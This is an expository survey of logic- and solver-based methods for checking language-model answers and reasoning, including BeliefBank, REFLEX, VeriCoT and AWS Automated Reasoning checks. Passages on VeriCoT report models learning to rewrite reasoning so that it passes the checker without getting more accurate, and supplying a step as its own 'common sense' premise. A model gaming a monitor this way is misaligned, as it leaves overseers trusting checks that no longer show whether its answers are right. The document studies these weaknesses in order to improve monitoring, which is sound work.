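Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, train a model to score arguments better. DF-QuAD computes a claim's strength from these scores, and training adjusts the model to bring this strength closer to 1 for true claims, 0 for false ones and 0.5 for uncertain ones. Training doesn't require labels for individual arguments. The finished system returns "uncertain" for strengths between one third and two thirds.

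Training the scorer largely closes the gap in accuracy between judging claims by the arguments for and against them and asking the model for a verdict directly. On 750 test claims, untrained scores from Qwen3-8B led to the right verdict 58.5% of the time, compared with 63.5% when the researchers asked the model directly. The best trained scorer reached 67.7%, slightly above the 65.9% of a version of Qwen trained to give verdicts directly. On a harder set of real-world claims, the same scorer reached 46.0%, compared with 40.6% for untrained scores and 48.5% for the best direct method. (These figures give equal weight to each of the three verdicts.)

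However, training may also make the scores harder to interpret. The most accurate scorer on the first dataset was worse than the untrained model at ranking arguments by quality. Its correlation with the expected order was 0.71, compared with 0.88 for the untrained model. It may have learned which scores lead to the right verdict more than which arguments are good. Adding argument ranking and consistency between paraphrases as training goals raised the correlation to 0.92 but lowered accuracy on the first dataset to 58.4%. Accurate verdicts are therefore not enough if an outsider relies on individual scores as an explanation.

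### Starting from arguments people have made

The arguments can come from sources other than the model's memory. In November 2026, Han and colleagues tested several methods on 2,186 yes-or-no questions about debates, court cases and online discussions, such as which side won. The original argumentative method, with the claim's starting score set at 0.5, was right 65.7% of the time with one layer and 64.6% with two. The same model was right 74.4% of the time when asked directly.

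Their own method, Qnt-Arg, reached 78.4%. It has the model write arguments from each speaker's perspective, using what that speaker said. It then scores each argument's validity separately from how well the argument supports or attacks its target. The claim's base score comes from a decision model, which gives probabilities for a fixed set of answers.

The decision model alone was right 77.0% of the time, so the arguments added only 1.4 points. But without the decision model's estimate and the separate scores, Qnt-Arg still reached 72.4%, well above the original method, which suggests that using the speakers' own arguments helps. The formula seems to help too, since accuracy was 75.1% when a language model received the same arguments, scores and starting estimate and gave the verdict itself.

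These questions are mostly about who won a dispute, which can differ from who was right, so the results may not apply to fact-checking. The arguments were most useful when the decision model's confidence was low. When its confidence was at least 80%, Qnt-Arg corrected 25 of its errors but introduced 33 new ones. A monitor might therefore do better to use the arguments only for low-confidence verdicts.

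## Repairing contradictions across many answers with a constraint solver

An argumentative language model evaluates one claim at a time, so it can accept several claims that can't all be true. Comparing claims in pairs can miss such a contradiction, as the university example showed. *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks* (Song, Son and Lee, 2025) gives a simpler case, in which a train arrives at either eight or nine, it doesn't arrive at eight, and it doesn't arrive at nine. These claims have the form "A or B", "not A" and "not B".

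Checking triples would catch this case, but 100 claims form 161,700 triples, compared with 4,950 pairs. Each check could also produce a false alarm. A checker that wrongly reported a contradiction in 1% of consistent pairs would raise about 50 false alarms on 100 consistent claims.

Checking claims in groups of any fixed size can also miss contradictions. Suppose ten claims about a conference put talk 1 before talk 2, talk 2 before talk 3, and so on, with the last claim putting talk 10 before talk 1. Any nine of these can be true together, but all ten can't. He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets*, prove that pairwise checks can't guarantee the consistency of a whole set. They also point out that splitting the claims into two batches may hide a contradiction that depends on claims from both.

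A solver can check all the claims at once, but when it finds a contradiction, it must reject at least one of them. BeliefBank and its successor REFLEX give every claim a numerical weight to determine which to reject.

### BeliefBank: confident answers and hand-checked rules

*BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) stores a model's yes-or-no answers to simple questions about animals and plants, along with its confidence in each. It also uses 2,612 rules from existing databases, such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail" and "if X is a bird, X isn't a fish". Each answer and rule has a weight, which is the penalty for changing the answer or breaking the rule. A solver then labels each statement true or false to minimize the total penalty, a problem called weighted MaxSAT (short for "maximum satisfiability").

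Kassner and colleagues measured consistency by taking the rules whose condition held and counting how often the conclusion held too. The solver raised this share from 72.5% to 96.0%. It also raised accuracy from 69.3 to 85.8, measured by an F1 score that penalises both missed truths and accepted falsehoods.

The model accepted many false statements, such as that a poodle is a bathroom, and the rules were well suited to correcting this. It accepted about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of the statements it accepted were true. The test also favoured the solver. The researchers labelled some facts by hand and derived the other labels from the same rules, so enforcing the rules pushed the answers towards the labels.

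### A small repair

Suppose a model answers yes to M (the museum is open on Mondays) with a confidence of 0.8, and yes to N (the museum is closed on Mondays) with a confidence of 0.7. Under a rule with a weight of 0.9, M and N can't both be true. The penalty is 0.8 for denying M, 0.7 for denying N and 0.9 for breaking the rule, so the solver denies N.

A new claim S, that all the museum's staff have Mondays off, has a confidence of 0.6. A second rule, also with a weight of 0.9, is that if S is true, N is true. The table shows the four lowest-penalty repairs that resolve the conflict in different ways.

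| Repair | Penalties | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Deny M | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Break the rule that M and N conflict | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Deny both N and S | 0.7 + 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Deny N and break the rule from S to N | 0.7 + 0.9 | 1.6 |

The solver marks M false instead. One related claim has reversed the verdict, although the model's confidence in M and N hasn't changed. The reversal is reasonable if S is independent evidence, but not if S repeats N's mistake in different words.

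The solver has to label every statement true or false, so giving up M means asserting that the museum doesn't open on Mondays, rather than just withdrawing the claim that it does.

### REFLEX: rules from the model itself

BeliefBank needs people to supply its rules. REFLEX, which Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models with Rationality*, introduced, gets them from the model. For a multiple-choice question, it works as follows:

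1. It turns each option into a statement.
2. It asks the model for premises that would together entail the statement, then for premises behind those, down to a fixed depth.
3. It asks the model whether each statement is true and whether each rule holds, and records the confidence of each answer.
4. It adds the denial of each statement, with a rule that exactly one of the two should be true. Further rules require at least one option to be true and discourage more than one.
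5. A solver finds the cheapest set of changes, and the system discards any rules that are still broken.

In one example, the question was whether giraffes or spiders give live birth. The model answered yes for both and was more confident about spiders. Its explanation was that spiders are rodents and rodents give live birth. But it also answered that spiders *don't* give live birth. The solver rejected the claim that they do, which left the giraffe as the answer.

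Kassner and colleagues tested REFLEX with a model of 11 billion parameters on three sets of science and reasoning questions. The figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Consistency before | Consistency after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 87.0 | 96.1 | 79.4 | 79.9 |
| OBQA | 88.2 | 95.9 | 74.0 | 75.0 |
| QuaRTz | 85.7 | 96.6 | 80.2 | 80.0 |

Consistency rose by 8 to 11 percentage points while accuracy hardly changed. This is possible because consistency is measured over all the rules in a graph, which has more than 350 nodes on average, while accuracy depends only on the chosen option. A repair deep in the graph can fix several broken rules without changing the chosen option. When a repair does change the answer, it can make a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right.

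The solver also works directly to reduce the number and weight of broken rules, so a gain in consistency was almost certain, but it cannot check whether a claim is true. BeliefBank's rules brought in outside information, most of it correct, whereas REFLEX takes its rules and its claims from the same model. That is probably why only BeliefBank became much more accurate.

Unlike the model alone, REFLEX derives its answer from a stored graph, so an outsider with the graph and the weights could rerun the solver and see which claims it changed.

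### Contradictions across related questions

A model that is asked several questions about the same situation may answer each one plausibly but contradict itself overall. Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, built a benchmark for this from 390 case files, each containing facts and rules about a situation such as a meeting schedule or an access policy. The model gets about five related questions at a time and decides for each one whether the case file entails a statement, contradicts it or leaves it unknown.

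The benchmark has three main measures of consistency:

- **Case satisfiability** is the share of question groups whose final answers can all be true together with the case file.
- **Contradiction density** is the share of steps at which a new answer makes a consistent record inconsistent.
- **Revision cost** is the average number of answers that would have to change to restore consistency.

In the repair system, the model translates each answer into a formula. An answer of "entailed" adds the statement to the record, "contradicted" adds its denial and "unknown" adds nothing. A solver checks the record after each answer. If the record is inconsistent, the solver returns a set of answers that conflict on their own, much like a nogood, and the model proposes a revision. The system accepts only revisions that pass the solver's check, and favours those that withdraw the fewest earlier answers.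 After two failed attempts, the system drops the new answer and marks the question "unknown". It can therefore retract a claim without denying it, which REFLEX can't do.

| Model | Satisfiability, no check | Satisfiability, check only | Satisfiability, check and repair | Revision cost, before → after repair | Accuracy, before → after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 1.9 → 0.3 | 0.80 → 0.85 |
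| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 2.1 → 0.4 | 0.78 → 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 1.9 → 0.3 | 0.79 → 0.83 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 2.2 → 0.5 | 0.76 → 0.81 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 2.6 → 0.7 | 0.74 → 0.79 |

Most of the gain in satisfiability came from the check alone, which replaces a conflicting answer with "unknown" and raised the average over the five models from 0.52 to 0.84. Letting the model try again raised it to 0.88, and showing the model which answers conflicted raised it to 0.91. The full system took about one and a half times as long as answering directly, while a majority vote over 20 sampled answers took more than two and a half times as long. Voting was about one point more accurate than the full system, but its satisfiability was only 0.53 to 0.63 because it treats each question separately.

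If the case file is consistent, correct answers cannot contradict each other, so a contradiction proves that at least one answer, or its translation, is wrong. This makes contradictions useful for monitoring. Consistency is much weaker evidence that the answers are correct. With repair, DeepSeek-R1's answers were consistent in 94% of the groups, but 15% of its individual answers were still wrong.

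Some of the results are hard to reconcile. Salla and colleagues argue that the gain didn't come from abstaining more, since the share of "unknown" answers hardly changed. But the check-only system has to change at least one answer to "unknown" in every group it fixes. In a wider comparison, it raised DeepSeek-R1's satisfiability from 0.62 to 0.92. With about five answers per group, that should have increased the share of "unknown" answers by roughly six percentage points, but the reported increase is one point.

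Contradiction density was still 0.12 to 0.22 with repair, depending on the type of case. This seems high given that about 90% of the groups ended up consistent, so the measure may include contradictions that the system then repaired. The paper gives no figure without repair for comparison. It also describes all its labels as solver-verified, but the solver check it reports covered only 50 case files, in which it found no errors.

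The translation step can also introduce errors. Annotators judged 91–95% of a sample of translations correct. If each translation has a 93% chance of being right and errors are independent, all five in a group will be right only about 70% of the time. Salla and colleagues found that the translation failures in their sample led the system to answer "unknown", which is safer than a false verdict but leaves the question unanswered.

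### When the cheapest repair removes a true claim

The main objection to weighted repair is that a model can assign high confidence to wrong answers. When it does, the repair with the lowest total penalty may leave an error in place and reject a true claim.

In both of the older systems, the solver sometimes overturned a correct answer. In BeliefBank, the model correctly answered that a rat isn't a cat. It also answered that rats catch mice and have tails, and several weak rules linked such features to cats. Together these rules outweighed the correct answer, and the solver changed it to say that a rat is a cat. In REFLEX, the model gave high confidence to two false claims, that river deltas are reservoirs and that a reservoir can always provide fresh water. These led the solver to overturn a correct answer about deltas. When Kassner and colleagues examined 50 questions that REFLEX got wrong,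 about 30% involved false claims that the solver had failed to correct. Another 30% or so involved missing rules.

A model can be confident in a wrong answer even when it is able to give the right one. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) examines questions that a model answered correctly when asked directly but got wrong under a differently worded prompt. In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, 9–43% of these errors came with high certainty. A solver that used these certainty scores as weights would tend to keep the high-certainty errors instead of correcting them.

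Giving every claim equal weight doesn't solve the problem. QXR, a system by He and colleagues, repeatedly asks a language model whether a group of claims is consistent, narrows each conflict to a minimal group of conflicting claims, and deletes a small set of claims to resolve every conflict it has found. In sets of about 30 claims from VitaminC, a fact-checking dataset, Claude Opus 4.6 kept 96.8% of the claims it should have kept when using QXR, compared with 57.4% when it repaired the whole set in one step. On another dataset, FEVER, the single step did slightly better, with 98.4% against 95.8%.

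QXR can prevent needless deletions, but the scoring counts any smallest repair as a success, even one that deletes the true claim in a contradictory pair. He et al. suggest penalizing the deletion of claims from reliable sources more heavily, and warn that automatic repair can suppress valid minority evidence.

A monitor could avoid some of this damage by reporting the conflict and the penalty for each repair before changing anything. In the museum example, denying M has a penalty of 0.8 and the next option has a penalty of 0.9, which is too close to choose between them. A person could then check the opening hours. A brief test of BeliefBank supports involving people early. After the first tenth of the questions, a person corrected all the false claims stored so far, about six on average. Final accuracy and consistency each rose by two points, beyond the direct effect of the corrections.

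### Reasoning with the contradiction left in

Unlike classical logic, a paraconsistent logic doesn't let every claim follow from a contradiction, so a program can keep contradictory claims and still draw sensible conclusions from the rest. Allen, Chhikara and colleagues apply such a logic to a language model's answers in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (2025). They ask the model separately whether it can verify each basic statement and whether it can refute it. The table shows the four possible results and how often each occurred when three larger models judged answers from SimpleQA, a set of factual questions.

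| Verified | Refuted | Status | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | True | 22.8% |
| No | Yes | False | 35.7% |
| Yes | Yes | Contradictory | 31.0% |
| No | No | Unknown | 10.6% |

The logic then combines these results. "P and Q" counts as verified if both parts are verified, and as refuted if either part is refuted. "P or Q" counts as verified if either part is verified, and as refuted only if both parts are refuted.

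Suppose the model both verifies and refutes M, but only verifies A, T and B. Then "M and A", the basis for a Monday visit, is contradictory. "T and B" is simply true, and so is "M and A, or T and B", the basis for some visit being possible. The conflict affects W but not V, much as it did under the grounded extension.

Allen and colleagues prove that using a model's answers in this way preserves the logic's soundness and completeness, so the program can derive every conclusion that is valid in the logic and no others. The proof requires the system to store each answer permanently, which also lets an outsider recompute the conclusions. The proof doesn't show that the answers are correct.

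In tests with six models on 400 proposed answers from each of two benchmarks, the two-question method raised the F1 score by about 0.06 on average compared with asking once whether an answer was right. However, it gave a definite verdict in only about 54% of cases and used about twice as many tokens. The single question always produced a verdict, so the two scores cover different sets of cases, and some or all of the gain may come from skipping the hard ones. A fairer comparison would let the single-question method skip its least confident answers too.

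The choice of model also had a large effect. In one comparison on SimpleQA, GPT models gave contradictory results 59.0% of the time and Claude models 19.6%. A contradictory result may therefore depend more on how a model responds to the two prompts than on the evidence for the claim.

The 2025 paper had no complete reasoning program. In an extended version, Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026) added one and tried it on medication safety. They entered 200 facts about drugs and 28 rules, some of them deliberately false, such as a rule that benzodiazepines aren't addictive. The program derived 712 further statements and asked GPT-4o about each. The program found 92 contradictions, including one for each of 25 opioids that the rules had classed as non-addictive. Despite these contradictions, it could still use the rest of the record.

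The count of 92 doesn't show how many false conclusions GPT-4o failed to challenge. The program also doesn't decide which side of a contradiction is right. Here the researchers knew the rules were wrong because they had planted the errors. A pharmacist who saw the same warning about a real database would have to find out whether the mistake was in the database or in GPT-4o's answer.

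## VeriCoT: checking written reasoning step by step in logic

A model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and a check on its answers alone won't reveal this. Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VERICOT*, describe a program that checks the reasoning a model writes before it answers. VeriCoT translates each step into a logical formula, and a solver tests whether the step follows from what came before. (The written steps may not match what the model actually used to choose its answer, as Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues note in *NSF-CoT*.)

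Written reasoning usually leaves out facts that the writer considers obvious, so few steps strictly follow from earlier ones. VeriCoT has a language model supply the missing premises. This lets far more reasoning pass the check, but it is also the method's main weakness.

### How VeriCoT checks a step

VeriCoT keeps a set of established statements, which starts empty and grows to include the premises and the steps it has accepted. It handles each step as follows:

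1. A language model translates the step into a formula, reusing the vocabulary of earlier formulas where it can. If the vocabulary lacks something, the model adds new terms and tries again, up to three times.
2. The solver tests whether the step and the established statements could all be true together. If they couldn't, VeriCoT reports a contradiction.
3. The solver then tests whether the established statements entail the step. It replaces the step with its denial, and if the result can't be true, the step follows and joins the set.
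4. If the step neither follows nor conflicts, a language model proposes premises from the question, the source document or common sense. VeriCoT translates these, discards any that contradict the established statements and combines the rest. If the step now follows, it joins the set along with its premises.

The reasoning passes only if every step does.

### Charlie's benefits

In the paper's example, Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. The question is whether he qualifies for benefits in 2023. Under the source document, a child qualifies if they are under 21 and live with a parent.

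| Step in the model's reasoning | Premise supplied | Where the premise comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob | The same statement | The question |
| Charlie is at most 18 in 2023 | A person's age is at most the current year minus their birth year | Common sense |
| A child who is 18 or younger and lives with a parent qualifies | A child who is under 21 and lives with a parent qualifies | The source document |
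| Charlie qualifies for benefits in 2023 | None needed | – |

The formula for the second step is age(charlie, 2023) ≤ 18. Its premise is ∀x, y: age(x, y) ≤ y − birthYear(x), where ∀ means "for all". Charlie was born in 2005, so the premise gives age(charlie, 2023) ≤ 2023 − 2005 = 18. The third step follows because anyone who is 18 or younger is also under 21.

If the last step had been that Charlie *doesn't* qualify, VeriCoT would have reported a contradiction. If the document had contained no rule about children, VeriCoT should have reported the third step as ungrounded, meaning that it couldn't find enough support for that step.

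The paper gives another example of a wrong step, "Charlie is at most 15", and says that it contradicts the premise about ages. But that premise sets only an upper limit of 18, so both statements would be true if Charlie were 14. To find a contradiction, VeriCoT would also need a lower limit. For example, a premise that a person's age is at least the current year minus their birth year minus one would make Charlie at least 17. Without a lower limit, VeriCoT should report the step as "ungrounded", but it would do so only if the model didn't supply a false premise that made the step follow.

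### The three error reports

Ungrounded steps were the most common problem in the tests. One ProofWriter puzzle included the fact that the mouse eats the tiger. The model's reasoning added that nothing else eats anything, and VeriCoT reported this claim as ungrounded. The model removed the claim, and the new version passed.

The remark was false, because the puzzle also says that the rabbit eats the dog. VeriCoT probably missed the contradiction because it checks for contradictions before it searches the source for new premises. A step can therefore conflict with the source document without being reported as a contradiction. The published pseudocode also appears to add an ungrounded step to the established statements after reporting it. Later steps could then pass by relying on that step, although the reasoning as a whole would still fail.

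The model's reasoning about a biomedical question led to a contradiction. The model argued that connexin hemichannels, which are channels in cell membranes, can deliver drugs because large therapeutic molecules pass through them. But it had stated in an earlier step that the channels admit molecules of up to 1,000 daltons (a unit of molecular mass), and according to a common-sense premise, these large molecules weigh more than that. The model then rewrote its argument around one type of hemichannel, Cx43, which according to the source admits both small molecules and macromolecules.

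The new version passed, but it contains much the same conflict. A macromolecule passing through a Cx43 channel would have to weigh both more than 1,000 daltons and no more than 1,000. The formulas are consistent only if there are no macromolecules, and the solver accepted them because none of them requires a macromolecule to exist.

VeriCoT reports a step as untranslatable if its logical language can't express the step or if the model keeps producing invalid formulas. In a tax-law case, the model wrote that there "might be jurisdictional implications" because the employer was American. VeriCoT couldn't express a mere possibility, so the model deleted the remark and the reasoning passed. This made the argument easier to check but removed a caveat that a lawyer might have wanted.

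### How much a pass says about the answer

Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, on ProofWriter, biomedical questions from BioASQ and tax-law questions from SARA. The figures below are percentages, except the number of questions. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Dataset | Questions | All answers: right | Reasoning that passed | Right after a pass | Right after a failure |
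|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 400 | 75.8 | 45.2 | 94.1 | 61 |
| BioASQ | 340 | 81.4 | 25.3 | 84.3 | 80 |
| SARA | 367 | 80.0 | 15.2 | 87.0 | 79 |

A pass is useful evidence that the answer is right on ProofWriter, but it adds little on BioASQ and SARA. Only about 86 pieces of reasoning passed on BioASQ, and two or three more of their answers were right than ordinary accuracy would predict. On SARA, the gain was about four answers.

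A failure is even less informative on these two datasets, because about four in five answers whose reasoning failed were still right. A monitor that flagged every failure would flag 85% of the SARA answers, most of them correct. ProofWriter may differ because its short, artificial sentences are much closer to logic than those in a medical abstract or a tax statute.

These figures also measure whether the final answer was right, not whether the reasoning was sound. The biomedical argument about Cx43 shows that faulty reasoning can pass the check and still lead to the expected answer.

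With the search for premises turned off, VeriCoT passed only 3.3%, 2.9% and 0.6% of the reasoning on the three datasets. A simpler method that translated the steps directly passed 10.0%, 5.9% and 4.8%. Most of VeriCoT's extra coverage therefore depends on premises that a language model supplied. The simpler method's passes were more reliable than VeriCoT's on ProofWriter and SARA, at 96.1% and 94.1%, but less reliable on BioASQ, at 72.2%.

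VeriCoT had mixed results in an outside comparison. In *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) used it to try to improve answers and compared it with ordinary written reasoning on 200 problems per dataset. On ProofWriter, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 80.1% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 74.0% to 80.6% for GPT-4o. On FOLIO, which has more complex sentences and more unstated assumptions, accuracy fell from 68.0% to 64.4% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 70.5% to 66.2% for GPT-4o.

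### Using the reports to correct and train models

When reasoning fails, VeriCoT can show the model the errors, formulas and premises, and ask it to try again. The table shows the effect of one such correction, in percent.

| Dataset | Passed, before → after | Right after a pass, before → after | All answers right, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2 → 60.1 | 94.1 → 90.1 | 75.8 → 74.1 |
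| BioASQ | 25.3 → 33.4 | 84.3 → 86.3 | 81.4 → 82.0 |
| SARA | 15.2 → 25.2 | 87.0 → 85.5 | 80.0 → 81.4 |

Much more reasoning passed, but the answers were hardly more accurate, so the model seems mainly to have learned to rewrite its reasoning in a form that VeriCoT accepts. On ProofWriter, reasoning that passed only after correction led to the right answer about 78% of the time, compared with 94.1% for reasoning that passed at the first attempt. The other two datasets showed no such clear drop. A monitor should still record how many attempts the reasoning needed to pass.

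Feng and colleagues also used VeriCoT to choose training examples for a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. The model reached 79.7% accuracy on BioASQ and 51.1% on ProofWriter when trained on reasoning that had passed, compared with 78.5% and 47.3% when trained on randomly chosen reasoning. The gain is modest, but choosing examples this way doesn't require knowing the right answers. Further training on pairs of passing and failing reasoning raised the pass rate by about four points on each dataset but left accuracy almost unchanged.

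For the conference version of the paper, Feng, Weir and colleagues (2026) added a reinforcement learning test with only four training steps. They compared rewarding right answers alone with rewarding both right answers and reasoning that passed the check. Adding the reward for passing raised the pass rate by about two points and accuracy by about one, but answers whose reasoning passed were about two points less likely to be right. On BioASQ, those answers were right 77.3% of the time, no better than the model's overall accuracy of 77.6%. The differences are small, but they suggest that passing a check becomes weaker evidence that an answer is right when a model is trained to pass it.

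### The problem of supplied premises

Adding the right premise can make any step follow, as long as the step doesn't contradict what is already established. The simplest such premise is the step itself. The solver would correctly confirm that the step follows, so a separate check is needed to determine whether the premise is acceptable.

In the Charlie example, the first premise is identical to the first step, which is harmless because the question states it. A tax-law example in the paper's appendix is more worrying. The source text said only that section 3306(c)(1) "applies to agricultural labor". In one step, the model claimed that the section covers *all* such labour. It supplied the same claim as a premise, labelled as common sense, and the step passed.

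Section 3306(c)(1) of the full statute, published in govinfo's *Internal Revenue Code*, excludes farm work from the definition of employment, but the exclusion generally doesn't apply if the employer pays farm workers $20,000 or more in a calendar quarter. The supplied premise is therefore false for large farms. VeriCoT had no access to the full statute, but common sense is still a poor basis for a claim about tax law. The error didn't affect the answer here because the employer had paid only $3,200.

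VeriCoT's safeguard is an optional judge, also a language model. For a premise from a document, the judge receives the document and checks whether it supports the premise. For a common-sense premise, the judge receives the context and the step the premise is meant to support, and checks whether the premise is acceptable. The table gives the percentage of premises that passed each test.

| Test | ProofWriter | BioASQ | SARA |
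|---|---|---|---|
| The document supports the premise | 96.4 | 87.3 | 93.5 |
| The common-sense premise is acceptable | 90.5 | 93.0 | 83.9 |
| The common-sense premise is necessary for the step | 77.4 | 81.1 | 77.0 |

Most premises passed, but the judge rejected about one in six of the common-sense premises on SARA, and a single bad premise is enough to support a bad step. Like the scores in argumentative language models, the judge's verdicts are only a model's judgements, and the paper doesn't compare them with human ones.

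People don't always agree about which premises are acceptable either. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) studied whether statements follow from clauses in confidentiality agreements. One clause lets the recipient use information only for the purpose for which it was disclosed. If the agreement states that purpose, it follows that the recipient can use the information only for purposes stated in the agreement, but the clause doesn't include that premise. Two annotators with training in formal reasoning agreed on 81% of the labels, and most of their disagreements were about whether the text gave enough support.

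The five models in that study tended to accept too many statements as following from the text. When asked directly, they did so wrongly in 12–30% of all cases. This suggests that a model acting as judge may also accept premises too readily.

Some evidence points the other way. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) asked GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 to translate and prove 303 logic problems, and found that the models mostly reported failure instead of forcing a proof. But VeriCoT puts more pressure on the model, because it explicitly asks for premises that would support a given step.

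Wang, Wei and colleagues propose a method that gives the model less freedom. When the facts don't determine an answer, the solver searches for a single missing fact that would. The model then judges only whether that fact follows from the problem or from common sense. It can still accept a fact that doesn't follow, but it can't word the premise to fit its argument.

VeriCoT could also use its solver to catch the simplest abuse, a common-sense premise that is logically equivalent to the step it is supposed to support. The premise already entails the step, so if the step by itself also entails the premise, VeriCoT could refer the premise to a person. In any case, a monitor should report passes that rely only on the source text separately from those that also need common sense.

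### A record that only grows

VeriCoT's set of established statements resembles a dependency record. It stores premises and conclusions and labels each premise with its source. An outsider with the stored formulas can rerun the solver and read the premises in plain English.

But the set doesn't record which statements support which. When "Charlie qualifies" passes, the solver has confirmed only that it follows from everything established so far. *VeryTrace*, another system for checking written reasoning, makes the dependencies between steps explicit, whereas with VeriCoT someone would have to work them out afterwards.

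VeriCoT also has no way to retract a statement. When a new step conflicts with the set, it always rejects the new step, even if an earlier premise was the mistake. Doyle's system may also reject the wrong claim, but it can withdraw an earlier assumption.

If the government abolished the rule for children under 21, deleting that premise wouldn't be enough, because the set also contains the third step, that a child who is 18 or younger and lives with a parent qualifies. "Charlie qualifies" would still follow from that step, although neither statement would have any support left.

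Adding a simple program to VeriCoT would fix this. When reasoning passes, the premises alone are supposed to entail every step, so the program could delete the abolished rule and test each step against the remaining premises. The steps about Charlie's birth and age would pass and the last two would fail, without another call to a language model. A step that relied on the deleted rule would still pass if the remaining premises entailed it. But if the document contained another rule under which Charlie qualified, VeriCoT would probably never have stored it, because it looks for new premises only when a step doesn't already follow.

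## Automated Reasoning checks: a commercial service that tests answers against a policy

VeriCoT has a language model supply premises during the check, so nobody can review them beforehand. Automated Reasoning checks, a service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, instead takes its rules from a written policy, such as an airline's refund terms. The company that runs a chatbot translates its policy into logic once and has experts review the result. The service then tests the chatbot's answers against those rules. It became generally available in August 2025, according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025).

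### Turning a policy into rules

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes how the service works. A program splits the policy into passages, and a language model turns each passage into variables, such as an employee's length of service, and rules that connect them. The rules are written in SMT-LIB, a standard language for solvers. The program then merges variables that seem to mean the same thing.

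Because this translation can contain errors, the service offers several ways to review it. It automatically checks for contradictory rules and unused variables. Experts can read each rule as an if-then sentence, which the program builds from templates so that no language model can introduce a mistake. They can also write test questions with expected verdicts.

Reading every rule is practical for a short policy, but a 274-page document produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables. For long policies, a solver can instead generate scenarios from the rules for a person to judge. In AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), an employee marks each scenario generated from a mortgage policy as possible or not. No language model has to translate these scenarios into logic, so any mismatch with the employee's judgment must come from the rules.

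### The seven verdicts

To test an answer, language models translate the question and answer into premises, which describe the situation, and a conclusion, which the answer asserts. A solver then checks them against the rules. The examples in the table assume that full-time employees qualify for parental leave after more than 12 months, that nobody else qualifies and that length of service can't be negative.

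| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The rules and premises entail the conclusion | "I'm full-time and have been here 18 months." "You qualify." |
| Invalid | The rules and premises entail the conclusion's denial | "I'm full-time and have been here 3 months." "You qualify." |
| Satisfiable | The conclusion could be true or false | "I've been here 18 months." "You qualify." |
| Impossible | The premises contradict the rules, or the rules contradict each other | "I've been here minus two months." "You qualify." |
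| Translation ambiguous | Too few translators agree | "Can they take leave?", with no sign of who "they" are |
| No translations | The policy's variables can't express the text | A question about the weather |
| Too complex | The text or its translation is too long to process | A very long answer about many benefits |

The solver looks for "Impossible" first, because a contradiction would make any answer both "Valid" and "Invalid".

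The "Invalid" example depends on the condition that nobody else qualifies. The sample rule in AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* states only that full-time employees with more than 12 months' service qualify. Under that rule alone, the result would be "Satisfiable", because the rule doesn't exclude other ways to qualify. Written policies often leave such exclusions unstated, so experts should check for them.

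### The park admission example

An and colleagues illustrate the service with a park that charges $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get a 40% discount, but any discount adds a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay up to half the fee with credits. Credits come in fives, cost $0.60 each and are worth $1 each, but using them caps the discount at 25%. A 10% tax applies to "the final expense". A senior with $35.40 asks whether they can visit in the low season, and a chatbot answers no.

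| Step | Without credits | With 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season fee | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After the senior discount | $22.50 | $28.125 |
| After the processing fee | $32.50 | $38.125 |
| What the visitor spends before tax | $32.50 | $9 on credits + $23.125 in cash = $32.125 |
| After 10% tax | $35.75 | $35.34 |

The credits bring the cost just within the budget. The solver returns "Satisfiable" and two scenarios, one in which the visitor uses credits and gets in and one in which they don't. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 wrongly classified the chatbot's answer as valid, on the assumption that the smaller discount would make credits a bad deal.

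"Satisfiable" is a lenient result, though. The visitor asked whether they *can* visit, and "no" is wrong because they can if they buy credits. The formula doesn't specify whether the visitor buys credits and tests only whether the rules exclude entry in every case.

The verdict also depends on what "final expense" means. An and colleagues apply the tax to the $32.125 that the visitor spends. If the tax applied to the full $38.125 fee, the visitor would pay $35.94 with credits. Neither option would then fit the budget, and the verdict on "no" would change to "Valid". The three translators agreed completely in this example because they translated only the question and answer. The rules already contained one reading of "final expense", so comparing their translations couldn't reveal the other reading.

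### When translators disagree

The service gives each translation a confidence score equal to the share of models whose own translations support it. Suppose one of the three models had translated the chatbot's answer as "entry is allowed". The original translation would score 2/3 and the other 1/3. By default, all three models must agree, so the service would return "Translation ambiguous" with both versions and a scenario in which they differ.

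A customer can lower the threshold to 2/3, which gives the majority version an ordinary verdict. The service still reports the disagreement as a separate finding, which AWS ranks as the worst result an answer can receive.

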